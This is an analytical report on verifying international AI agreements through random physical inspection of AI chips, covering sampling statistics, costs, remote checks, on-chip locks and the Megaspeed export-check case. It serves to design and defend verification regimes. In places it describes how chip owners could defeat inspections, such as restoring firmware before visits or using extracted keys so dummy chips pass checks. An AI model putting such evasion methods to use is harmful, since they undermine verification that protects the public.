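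Cameras can cover the time between announcing an inspection and reaching the items to be checked. Boyer and colleagues propose that the IAEA switch on cameras in an enrichment plant when it announces a visit, so that the operator cannot remove undeclared cylinders unseen. In a data centre, cameras could cover the server rooms and exits during the same period and record nothing the rest of the year.

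Chips might also move between sites, so inspectors who visit nearby sites on different days could count some chips twice and miss others. Visiting all of an owner's nearby sites at the same time prevents this, but ten sites would then need ten teams. One team could do the work over ten days if the owner agreed to stop all transfers and the inspectors sealed the doors of each server room, so that nobody could move a chip without breaking a seal. Sealing rooms takes fewer inspectors but stops repairs, so it suits only short inspection rounds.

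### Chips in transit

A warehouse or data centre that often ships chips could answer many inspection requests by saying that the chip has just left. Baker therefore proposes that sites hold each chip for a minimum period after receiving it. The idea comes from nuclear plants, where operators agree to keep cylinders for a set "residence time".

The length of time needed depends on how often inspectors come. Boyer and colleagues calculated combinations of the two for a model enrichment plant that give about a 50% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

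| Random visits a year | Days the operator must hold each cylinder |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

In every row, the visits multiplied by the days come to about 200, so the expected number of visits during a cylinder's time on site is about one half. Boyer and colleagues prefer 10 to 14 visits, because fewer would make the operator wait too long and more would take up too much of the IAEA's time. The rule would be less burdensome for AI chips, because a data centre could run them throughout the holding period, while a uranium cylinder must stay unused. It would burden distributors most, because their business is moving chips on.

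A chip in transit should stay on the list, with a deadline for its arrival. If the draw selects it, the receiving site has to present it for inspection when it arrives.

### Alterations that the owner can undo

Repeated rounds work best when an alteration lasts. CNAS calculates that checking 229 of 1 million exported chips gives a 90% chance of detecting that 10,000 are missing. It proposes a new draw every two weeks, with enough checks to reach that 90% chance in any six-month period. The calculation assumes that the chips stay missing. If they were back in place for most of the draws, the chance of detection would be far lower.

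Boyer and colleagues give a formula for violations that inspectors can see only while they last. If a violation is visible for T of the T₀ days on which it could happen, the chance that at least one of r random visits falls on one of those days is

1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r.

In one example, an enrichment plant needs 19 days to make one significant quantity of undeclared uranium and avoids doing so during the 14-day annual stocktake, which leaves 351 days of the year. Inspectors need 13 visits over those 351 days for a 50% chance of detecting the violation. This assumes that any visit during the 19 days reveals it. Chip inspectors who check only a sample could miss a violation, so they would need more visits for the same chance.

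Firmware is the hardest case because an owner may be able to restore it in less time than even a two-hour notice allows. Shavit found that a longer run does not escape repeated sampling. A run that takes twice as long uses half as many chips but faces twice as many checks, so its chance of discovery hardly changes. This finding depends on the evidence still being on the chip when inspectors arrive. If the owner restores the firmware before every visit, the checks find nothing, however long the run lasts.

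A year of monthly visits, with 156 chips checked at each, has a 95% chance of finding at least one of 16,000 altered chips among 10 million, but only if the altered firmware is visible at all 12 visits. The chance falls to 78% if it is visible at only six visits, and to 22% if it is visible at only one. Unannounced visits restore part of Shavit's result. If half of all visits are unannounced, a run that takes twice as long spans twice as many unannounced visits, and doubling the number of checks brings the chance back to 95%.

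A better solution is for the chip to keep evidence of the alteration after the owner has undone it. For example, it could keep a counter that goes up whenever the firmware changes and that no software can reset, or a signed log of every firmware version it has run. An inspector could then find a past alteration at any later visit, even if it was made and undone between visits. If an owner ran altered firmware on 500,000 of 10 million chips for 12 days between two monthly visits, an inspector making 156 checks at the next visit would have a better than 99.9% chance of finding a trace.

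Tamper evidence does the same for physical changes. If someone opens a sealed server and later restores it, the seal stays broken. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that such measures help to detect violators but cannot prevent tampering, so enforcement is also needed.

An inspector who has never seen a chip before must be able to interpret its log and seals. With 156 checks a month from 10 million chips, the average chip would wait more than 5,000 years between inspections, so inspectors would almost never have an earlier reading to compare. The log therefore has to go back to the chip's manufacture or to the start of the agreement, and the owner has to enter each legitimate update and repair in the mailbox on the day it happens. An inspector can then treat any firmware change or broken seal without a matching entry as a failure. For older chips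 without a protected log, inspectors would have to rely on unannounced visits.

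## What would the inspections cost in staff, money and lost computing?

An inspection round has four costs: the inspectors' travel, the technicians' work opening the racks, the inspectors' work testing the chips, and the revenue lost while the chips are off. No inspectorate does this work yet, so the prices below are assumptions, based on published figures where those exist.

### Four prices and six cases

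The model uses these prices:

- A site visit costs $20,000. It pays for two inspectors who each spend five working days on travel, preparation and the report, plus flights and hotels. CNAS puts the cost of one US government inspector at about $300,000 a year with overheads, or some $1,360 per working day.
- Opening a rack costs $1,000, for eight hours of technicians' work. They shut the rack down, disconnect the liquid cooling, take out the right part and start everything again.
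- Testing a chip costs $300. This combines the same $300,000 salary with Shavit's assumption that an inspector checks 1,000 chips a year.
- Lost computing costs $3 per chip-hour. An open rack of 72 chips stays off for eight hours, which costs $1,728.

The $3 figure is rough. A $3 million rack that lasts four years costs $1.19 per chip-hour, before electricity, buildings, networks, staff and profit.

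The figures in the table are for 100,000 chips at each site, one inspection round a year and a 95% detection probability. Sample sizes grow with the installed base and shrink as the violation threshold rises, as the sampling formulas predict. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

| Installed base, altered chips to catch | Chips tested | Racks opened | Site visits | Opening racks | Testing chips | Lost computing | Total |
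|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, catch 10,000 | 29 | 29 | 20 | 29 | 9 | 50 | 108 |
| 100,000, catch 1,000 | 298 | 269 | 20 | 269 | 89 | 465 | 843 |
| 1 million, catch 10,000 | 299 | 296 | 200 | 296 | 90 | 511 | 1,097 |
| 1 million, catch 1,000 | 2,990 | 2,694 | 200 | 2,694 | 897 | 4,655 | 8,446 |
| 10 million, catch 10,000 | 2,994 | 2,962 | 2,000 | 2,962 | 898 | 5,118 | 10,979 |
| 10 million, catch 1,000 | 29,912 | 26,946 | 2,000 | 26,946 | 8,974 | 46,563 | 84,482 |

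Lost computing is the largest item in every row, at about half the total, while testing the chips accounts for a tenth or less. A faster way to open a rack would therefore save much more than a faster test. In the last row, the total falls from $84 million to $50 million if racks are off for two hours, and rises to $178 million if they are off for a whole day. If computing is priced below about $1.74 per chip-hour, the technicians cost more than the idle chips.

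With monthly rounds, inspectors can split the sample into twelve parts, but they have to make every trip twelve times. The next table assumes that they visit every site each month.

| Installed base, altered chips to catch | Inspectors needed | Cost per year | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, catch 10,000 | Under 1 | $0.33 million | Site visits (73%) |
| 100,000, catch 1,000 | Under 1 | $1.1 million | Lost computing (44%) |
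| 1 million, catch 10,000 | 6 | $3.3 million | Site visits (73%) |
| 1 million, catch 1,000 | 8 | $10.6 million | Lost computing (44%) |
| 10 million, catch 10,000 | 58 | $33 million | Site visits (73%) |
| 10 million, catch 1,000 | 84 | $106 million | Lost computing (44%) |

The violation threshold determines which cost is largest, and the size of the stock mostly scales the total. With a threshold of 10,000 chips, inspectors spend most of their time travelling to sites where they test two or three chips. The most expensive row comes to $106 million, which is 0.04% of the roughly $263 billion worth of computing that 10 million chips produce in a year at $3 per chip-hour.

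Nuclear inspections show a similar pattern. *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria* (Mullen and Reardon, 1981) varied seven inputs in a computer model of IAEA inspections at uranium fuel plants. The plant's throughput, the quantity to detect and the required detection probability had the most effect on how many days of work the inspectors needed. For chips, the detection probability has the least effect of the three. Raising it from 95% to 99% increases every item except travel by roughly half.

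### When one rack stops the whole job

The model leaves out dependencies between racks. In a large training run, the chips work in step, and if one rack drops out, the rest wait until the job restarts without it. If each opening delayed a 10,000-chip job by half an hour, the lost computing would cost $15,000, almost nine times as much as the rack's own idle time. In the last row of the first table, these delays would add about $400 million to the $84 million cost.

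An owner can cut this by taking out all the selected racks at once. If all 100,000 chips at a site stop for half an hour, the loss is $150,000, or $15 million for 100 sites. But nearly a fifth of the site's racks would be out for eight hours, so the job would have to run on fewer chips or the owner would need many spare racks. If inspections were monthly, fewer than 2% of the racks would be out at a time, but twelve stops a year would cost $180 million across the 100 sites, more than all the other costs combined.

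Inspections might cost less if inspectors sealed the selected racks on arrival and opened them when the job next stopped for some other reason. If chips fail at 0.45% a year, the rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 100,000 chips would average more than one failure a day, so the inspectors would seldom wait long. A seal keeps anyone from swapping a chip but not from reloading its firmware over the network, so the inspectors would have to record the firmware's state before sealing the rack.

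Taking an older eight-chip server offline for eight hours loses $192 of computing, so inspecting a sample of 298 chips would cost about $57,000 in lost computing, compared with $465,000 for 72-chip racks. Owners could recover most of this saving with a rack that lets technicians remove a tray of four chips while the other 68 keep running.

Logging could waste far more computing time than the inspections. Shavit warns that whenever a chip freezes to log its weights, about once every ten days, the other chips in the run may have to wait. A job with 10,000 chips would have about 1,000 freezes a day. If each one held up the whole job for a second, the job would lose 1.2% of its time, and a job with 100,000 chips would lose 12%. The inspections in the most expensive row lose about 0.02%.

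Shavit therefore suggests taking snapshots as rarely as possible. With a tenth as many snapshots, a chip used in a forbidden run for 30 days would have a 26% chance of holding a snapshot from it, down from 95%, and inspectors would need nearly four times as many checks. The trade looks good, because quadrupling the $84 million inspection bill adds about $250 million, while 1% of the computing of 10 million chips is worth $2.6 billion.

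### Shavit's 232 inspectors

Shavit estimates 232,000 checks a year for 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 operations. That would take 232 inspectors doing 1,000 checks each a year. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

One thousand checks a year per inspector is four or five per working day, which Shavit thought realistic, "especially if those chips are brought to a central location". If inspectors instead travel to 100 sites every month, trips and reports take up the time of another 55 inspectors. The total of about 290 inspectors is still close to the IAEA's number.

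The owners' workload has grown much more since Shavit wrote. The 10 million chips would fill about 139,000 racks of 72, and monthly rounds would require some 217,000 rack openings a year, taking each rack offline about one and a half times a year. If each opening takes eight hours of work, the owners would need nearly 1,000 technicians, four times the number of inspectors Shavit calculated. The whole programme would cost around $690 million a year, more than half of it in lost computing, assuming no opening interrupts a larger job.

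These figures follow from the low limit on training. To catch a training run the size of Grok 4's on the same chips, inspectors would need about 4,600 checks a year, which five people could do at Shavit's rate.

### Baker's comparison with nuclear power

Baker measured the cost of inspections as the share of world output lost when they interrupt production. Sales of nuclear energy make up 0.4% of world output, and he assumed that the average nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to inspections. That gives 0.4% × 2/365, or about 0.002% of world output. The two-day figure is a guess. The IAEA says a full stocktake at a large facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, but it gives no average for the interruption.

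To detect the smaller violation in Baker's sampling estimate, 10,000 chips for a year, inspectors would need to check 0.023% of all chips each year, however many there are. Baker assumed that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day, so the loss is 0.023% × 100/365, or 0.006% of the chips' output. To be very conservative, he also assumed that AI chips produce all of world output, which makes the loss 0.006% of world output, three times the nuclear figure.

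Baker's allowance of 100 idle chips, or 2,400 chip-hours per check, is enough for a single rack. A 72-chip rack loses 576 chip-hours in eight hours and 1,728 in a day. The allowance is too low if the check interrupts a large job. A half-hour stop loses 5,000 chip-hours on 10,000 chips and 50,000 on 100,000 chips, and the larger loss is about 21 times Baker's figure.

Assuming that AI chips produce all economic output is a much larger error in the other direction. At $3 an hour, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would yield about $526 billion of computing a year. That is around 0.4% of a world economy of some $120 trillion, the same share as nuclear energy. With Baker's other numbers unchanged, inspections would waste about $33 million of computing a year, compared with $2.6 billion for nuclear inspections. The chip loss would exceed the nuclear one only if both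 every check stopped a job on 100,000 chips and the threshold were 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, in which case it would be about $7 billion.

Baker also argued that the inspection burden cannot outgrow the economy. He reasoned that 2.5 billion chips at $1,000 each would cost $2.5 trillion, about what the world spends on research and development, so a larger stock would require a larger economy. Chips now cost about $42,000 each, roughly 40 times what he assumed, so 2.5 billion of them would cost $105 trillion, close to a year's world output. Prices would have to fall a long way before inspectors faced a stock of that size.

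### Checks by post

CNAS has published the only itemised budget, for a US programme to check exported chips. Owners would mail the selected chips to one of 30 US commercial offices around the world, where an official would read the chip's identity and look for tampering. CNAS estimates about $200 per check, including under ten minutes of an inspector's time. The fixed costs come to $10.8 million a year:

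- $9.9 million for 33 staff, with three in a central office and one in each of the 30 offices abroad
- $0.8 million for 100 spare chips at $40,000 each, replaced every five years, which owners could use while theirs were away
- $0.12 million for cameras and scanners

At 500 checks a year the programme would cost $10.9 million, or nearly $22,000 per check. At 5,000 it would cost $11.8 million, or about $2,400 per check. CNAS puts the cost of a programme able to make 30,000 checks at $10–12 million, but at its own prices, that many checks would cost $16.8 million, or $560 each. A check in the on-site model costs about $2,800, mostly for opening racks and for computing lost while they are open.

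CNAS thinks the disruption would be slight because data centres already replace failed chips. Under its proposal, inspectors would check one chip in 2,000 a year, 10 to 100 times fewer than fail. This applies to chips that an owner can send by post. For chips in liquid-cooled racks, the owner would still have to shut down the rack to remove one, so posting it would mainly spare the inspector a journey.

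That saving is large for small owners. Suppose a million of the 10 million chips are at 1,000 small sites with 1,000 chips each, and inspectors sample 0.3% of all chips a year, spread over monthly rounds. About 22% of the small sites would have a chip selected each month. Inspectors would make 2,600 trips a year, at a cost of $53 million, to test about 3,000 chips. Postal checks of those chips would cost around $600,000 plus the fixed costs, but they would show only which country each chip was in, so inspectors would still need to make some visits.

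### What existing inspectorates can do

The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. Monthly visits to 100 data centres would add 1,200 a year, or about 40% of that. Baker cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres in the world, only some of which hold the most advanced chips. Monthly visits to 1,000 sites would add 12,000 a year, about four times the IAEA's total, so an inspectorate would have to visit less often or cover fewer sites.

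A single thorough visit would take about as much work as a nuclear inspection. Under the 1,000-chip threshold with one round a year, inspectors would test about 300 chips at each 100,000-chip site. This would take about 76 working days, including travel and the report, compared with up to 140 for a stocktake at a large nuclear facility.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works on a smaller scale, with about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 for all kinds of controlled goods, according to CNAS. About a tenth took place before the government granted a licence, to confirm that the buyer was genuine, and the rest were post-shipment verifications. Monthly visits to 100 data centres would add 1,200 checks a year, more than doubling this work.

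When CNAS published its paper in 2023, BIS's budget for administering and enforcing export controls had grown by only about 2.5% in real terms since 2020. CNAS asked Congress to give BIS another $57 million a year, including the $10–12 million for chip checks. It also suggested that countries such as Singapore and Malaysia run their own checks, with training from BIS. BIS has had more to do since then, because the export rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to MeriTalk.

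### The Megaspeed check

The best-known recent check by BIS, of the Singapore cloud-computing company Megaspeed, shows how little a single visit may establish. Megaspeed bought about $2 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips within a year, and the US government opened an investigation in 2024 into whether any had gone on to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the check on Megaspeed was a post-shipment verification on 24 June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Alice Huang, then a senior figure at the company, was there. In a joint statement, two US departments described an "on-site, in-person, end-use check" by US agents and Singaporean officers, who also interviewed her (The Business Times, *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June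 2025*, 2026). Singapore's police later found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over server purchases, but they are still investigating the company.

In the reported accounts, neither government said how many chips the agents examined or how they chose them. In November 2026, Megaspeed said it had cooperated with the inspections. It did not disclose how many chips it owns, which models they are or what the agents looked at, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

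The agents may not have seen many chips. The ministry says the companies under investigation exported their servers through Singapore to Malaysia without selling them in Singapore. Even a careful search of an office in Singapore could not show whether those servers were still in Malaysia. According to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese report that relays the New York Times, US officials had visited a Malaysian data centre of Megaspeed's subsidiary in September 2024 and found some chips still in their boxes, which made them suspicious but proved nothing.

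A random sample would have been affordable. At about $40,000 each, $2 billion buys some 50,000 chips. If 1,000 of them were missing, about 150 checks across all the declared sites would have had a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. For eight-chip servers at two sites, the modelled cost is roughly $260,000, or 0.013% of the price of the chips. Inspectors would have needed a declared list with the position of every chip and permission to enter data centres in each country.

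The follow-up took much longer than the check, and an inspectorate that budgets only for visits would have nobody to do it. On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit, the US government moved to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Singapore's police say they asked the US authorities several times for help in getting records from the server maker Supermicro and received little. Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local arm at the FBI's request, and an unnamed Indonesian official said they found server racks there but no chips (The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country.

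Good records can replace some inspection work. In November 2026, Taiwan's Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte did not need to send anyone to Malaysia to identify the buyer.

Inspectors abroad also need their hosts' consent. Singapore's prime minister said his government could "facilitate checks by the US government" but would not itself enforce other countries' export controls, according to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026). Joint visits add the cost of the host's officials.

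### Escorts and distrust

Owners will not let foreign inspectors walk alone past customers' servers. If two escorts accompany each inspector during the tests, the most expensive case in the first table needs about 60 escorts. At $300,000 a year each, they add $18 million, or a fifth, to the total.

An owner could also refuse to reuse a chip after an inspector has handled it, for fear that the inspector has planted something in it. Replacing all 29,912 sampled chips would cost about $1.26 billion, 15 times as much as the rest of the programme. It would therefore be cheaper to have the owner's technicians do all the handling while inspectors watch and read the results. Inspectors would then need to keep each chip in view on its way to the test bench to check that the technicians had not swapped it.

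Sending servers to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests, requires freight instead of escorts and leaves chips idle for days instead of hours. A 72-chip rack that is away for three days loses about $15,500 worth of computing, nine times as much as a rack opened for eight hours, so shipping suits single servers better than whole racks.

Baker expects owners to object to inspectors for fear of spies and saboteurs, and thinks better methods of inspecting chips without exposing data could meet most of this concern. He notes that states accepted a remaining risk in nuclear inspections, where inspectors also come close to secrets. Research on these methods would be a separate cost, and he considers it a condition for any agreement.

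### Who pays

If the inspectorate and the owners each covered their own costs, the owners would pay most of the total. In the most expensive case in the first table, the inspectorate would spend $11 million on travel and testing, while the owners would bear $73 million in technicians' time and lost computing, or 87% of the total. The inspectorate would then have little reason to limit how many racks it opens, since each additional rack would cost it only $300 for the chip test.

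If the inspectorate paid owners a fixed sum for each rack it opened, it would have to take their lost computing into account. The sum should be an agreed average, because owners who set their own price could claim that every inspection had stopped a huge job. Fixed payments would also give owners a reason to design racks that technicians can open quickly, since owners would keep any money left after covering their losses.

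A levy on chip buyers could fund the inspections. Spread over 10 million chips, $84 million is about $8.50 per chip per year. A levy of 0.1% on the price of a $42,000 chip would cover that for five years, and the rate would be 0.13% with monthly rounds. The levy would be easy to collect at TSMC's factories, although Huawei's chips would need a separate arrangement. Funding from taxes or treaty contributions would depend on yearly politics, and the inspectorate could face the shortages that Cochran described at the IAEA.

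Under a levy, everyone who buys a chip would pay for inspections that mostly concern a few very large owners. A university laboratory buying eight chips would pay about $340 in total. CNAS would exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection for as long as they remain a small part of the market.

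## How much sampling would remote checks or permanent monitoring replace?

A remote check that inspectors trust could cut the physical sample to a quarter of its size or less, but not if the owner knows how to fool it. Inspectors stationed permanently at a site could replace most sampling, and at a few very large sites this can be cheaper than sampling when the violation threshold is small. Recent proposals all keep some physical inspection and differ mainly in what the inspectors examine.

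### Reports from every chip

Servers at known locations can check roughly where a chip is without a visit, by running the same signed identity test that an inspector would use and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 km away. An owner can only make the reply slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software versions of this method as feasible in the near term. It cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. At the prices in the cost model, $1 million would pay for about 350 physical checks.

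The weak point is the chip's secret key. If an owner extracts it, a small computer near the server can answer for a chip on another continent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group concerned with extreme risks from AI, therefore also describes a low-tech method. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leaves. This could start immediately, but owners would have to let the inspectors in. More generally, the paper argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

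*Verifying International Agreements on AI* doubts that the security features of current chips would hold up. Researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD features in 2024 alone, and manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in the hardware of a chip they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The paper therefore proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone:

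- security features inside the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Physical inspection supports the first three layers and is not a separate layer. Inspectors would check random chips for tampering unless the chips were tamper-proof, meaning that tampering fails or destroys the chip. They would also open a random sample of the sealed enclosures that protect monitoring equipment and follow randomly chosen chips from the factory to their destruction.

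*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips only need to be tamper-evident, meaning that attacks leave traces an inspection can find. A state laboratory can open and edit one chip, but editing thousands would be implausibly expensive. The paper considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture more serious, because it would spread to a whole production run. It describes inspections as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. By an estimate it cites, chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so inspectors would have to work without them into the early 2030s.

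Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of tiny locks into each new chip. Each lock blocks an essential function, such as routing data, unless the lock has recently received a licence. The lock generates a random number, and an outside authority issues the licence by signing that number. Ten thousand locks would take up less than 1% of a chip like the H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

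The locks would disable stolen chips, but they might not expose an owner who diverts its own chips. Petrie expects licence requests to pass through the owner, who could forward them from a secret site and keep the chips running. Inspectors would still have to check that chips are present. But once they found chips missing, the authority could stop issuing licences, and the missing chips would shut down when their current licences ran out, perhaps within days.

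Petrie also suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of newly made chips, in case someone altered the locks in the factory. A few chips are enough only if the change is in the design. If 1% of chips are affected, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires a sample of 299 chips, worth about $12.6 million. This sampling doesn't help with chips that have already shipped.

### Sampling records as well as hardware

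*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes a way to avoid relying on the chips at all. Small devices on the network cables would copy the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers and compute hashes of it. The inspectors would receive the hashes, and the owner would keep the data.

1. The inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
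2. The owner loads the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre.
3. The computers confirm that the data produce those hashes, repeat the calculation and test whether it broke the rules.
4. At least three sets of computers do this separately. The owner trusts one, the inspectors another and a third party the last. No result leaves the room unless they agree.

Sampling requests follows the same statistics as sampling chips. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day and that inspectors test random requests with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data. One published system took 803 seconds per proof on one chip, so 100 chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If all of them pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke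 the rules.

If all requests are about the same size, 0.028% of them is the work of 56 chips out of 200,000. Finding at least one of 56 altered chips by physical sampling would take about 10,400 checks, almost the same as the number of proofs. But a proof uses about 67 cents' worth of computing, while a physical check costs about $2,800. Inspectors can also retest old records when they have better software.

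The 803 seconds are for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, if the trend in that system continues. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not exactly reproduce the rounding in real AI calculations, and fixing this efficiently is an open problem. That is one reason Cankaya prefers the sealed computers for now.

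Records cover only the traffic that passes through the monitoring devices. If an owner runs a hidden cable around them or moves chips to another building, there is no record to sample. In Cankaya's scheme, inspectors or their sensors therefore continuously watch who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch, the cables of the monitoring devices, the outer perimeter and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors also make random physical checks of the optical parts that direct the data, the sensors, the origin of the monitoring equipment and any seals. The AI chips need no detailed examination, so most of the physical sampling shifts to the monitoring equipment.

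### How many checks a remote check saves

Suppose a remote check catches the violation with probability r and the physical sample catches it with probability p. If the two fail independently, both miss it with probability

(1−r)(1−p).

The table shows how many chips inspectors must then check for a combined 95% chance of detection when 1,000 of 100,000 chips are altered.

| Remote check catches the violation (r) | Sample must catch it (p) | Chips to check |
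|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 298 |
| 50% | 90% | 229 |
| 80% | 75% | 138 |
| 90% | 50% | 69 |
| 95% | 0% | 0 |

When r is 90%, a remote check cuts the number of physical checks needed from 298 to 69. When the sample is a small part of the stock, a remote check replaces about ln(1/(1−r)) × N/M physical checks, so it saves the most where altered chips are rare. For 1,000 altered chips among 10 million, the sample falls from 29,912 to 6,929, which lowers the cost of a yearly round in the cost model from $84 million to about $22 million.

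In these formulas, r is the chance of catching the violation as a whole. Random errors in single reports hardly matter, because every chip can report every day. Even if each report had only a 1% chance of exposing an altered chip, one day of reports from 1,000 altered chips would almost certainly expose at least one. The remote check fails mainly when the owner has a way to fool it that works on all the altered chips, so an r of 90% means that the inspectors see a 10% chance that the owner has such a method.

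Suppose the owner has extracted the secret keys of 1,000 chips, sold the chips and replaced each with a dummy that holds its key. The dummies answer the remote check correctly. They also pass an inspector's identity test, which requires a signature from the same key, even if the inspector disconnects the network first. If the inspectors rely on that test, their sample fails whenever the remote check fails. The combined chance of detection stays at 90%, whether they check 69 chips or all 100,000, although inspectors who check 69 would think it was 95%.

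Running a demanding calculation on each sampled chip would restore the saving, because a dummy has the key but not the speed. When the two checks may share a weakness, the chance that both miss is (1−r)(1−p′), where p′ is the sample's chance of success given that the remote check has already failed. With r at 90%, the sample needed for 95% overall grows quickly with the overlap:

| Chance that a method that beats the remote check also beats the visit | Chips to check |
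|---|---|
| 0% | 69 |
| 25% | 110 |
| 40% | 179 |
| 50% | 99,001 |

In the last row, inspectors have to check so many chips that the sample is certain to include an altered one. Above 50%, no sample is large enough.

Even full independence does not help against an owner who has already tested its method of defeating the remote check, which Cankaya notes it could do in secret on a replica of the monitoring system. Only the physical sample could then catch the owner, and 69 checks give a 50% chance of doing so. By Avenhaus's rule, that deters the owner only if it would gain less from cheating than it would lose by being caught. Inspectors should therefore keep the full 298 checks for owners who might be able to defeat the remote check, above all states with their own chip laboratories, and use the smaller sample for ordinary companies.

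Whistleblowers combine better with physical checks, since a weakness in chip security does not stop an employee from reporting a violation. If they had a 50% chance of revealing it, they would replace 69 of the 298 checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programmes need no new technology but calls their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. A small, trusted team could remove 1,000 chips, which fill about 14 racks.

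### Inspectors who stay

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a MIRI draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, which the draft describes as likely to be necessary for robust checks on their use. Better on-chip mechanisms could later reduce the number of inspections and let owners use their chips more freely.

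The sampling formulas support this choice. At full speed, 32 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 operations in a year. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 32 altered chips, inspectors would have to check 8.9% of the stock every year. For 20 million H100s, that is about 1.8 million checks, which would take 1,800 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks each. The draft would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inspectors could not find such groups by sampling a list, so the draft relies on intelligence agencies, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of specific suspected sites.

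The cost of permanent staff depends on the number of sites and hardly at all on the threshold. Suppose 1 million chips are in ten data centres, each with two entrances that are always guarded by an inspector. Covering all shifts at one entrance takes about five people, so the ten sites need 100. At CNAS's figure of $300,000 per inspector, they cost $30 million a year. The table compares this with one yearly round of sampling at the prices in the cost model.

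| Altered chips to catch | Chips to check | Yearly sampling | Permanent posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 299 | $1.1 million | $30 million |
| 1,000 | 2,990 | $8.4 million | $30 million |
| 100 | 29,500 | $42 million | $30 million |
| 32 | 89,400 | $65 million | $30 million |

Permanent posts are cheaper than sampling when the threshold is below about 200 chips, and they can catch a removal as it happens. If the same million chips were spread over 1,000 small sites, permanent posts would need 10,000 people and cost $3 billion. Sampling the chips with a threshold of 1,000 would cost about $27 million, mostly for travel.

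Inspectors at the doors can see chips leaving or arriving, but they cannot see a firmware change, so the site still needs a remote check or a sample of chips inspected for tampering. Cameras could replace some of these inspectors, but they may fail or lose footage. If that happens, inspectors could fall back on a random sample.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes another continuous restriction, limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips normally exchange in training. A site of 100,000 chips would have about 781 such groups. If a secret run the size of Grok 4's used 16,000 of the chips, it would need illegal cables on 125 groups.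 Inspectors could check the outside cables of 17 random groups without opening a rack, and would have a 95% chance of finding an illegal one.

This protection may weaken. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights using computers on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

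### When to count everything

Sampling saves little once the sample includes chips from almost every rack. For a 95% chance of detecting a violation involving M of N chips, inspectors check about 3N/M chips, or an average of 216/M per 72-chip rack. When M is 72, that is three per rack, and about 95% of the racks contain at least one sampled chip. As a rule of thumb, inspectors may as well open every rack once the violation threshold, M, is no larger than the number of chips in a rack. For eight-chip servers, they may as well open every server at a threshold of about eight.

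Suppose 10 of the 100,000 chips at one site are missing. To have a 95% chance of noticing, inspectors must check 25,886 chips, which means shutting down and opening practically all of the 1,389 racks, at a cost of about $3.8 million. If reading a serial number takes an inspector a minute, reading the other 74,000 adds about $210,000, or some 5%, and makes the inspectors certain to notice even one missing chip. Testing those other chips for tampering at $300 each would add over $22 million, so checking every chip is much easier to justify for presence than for tampering.

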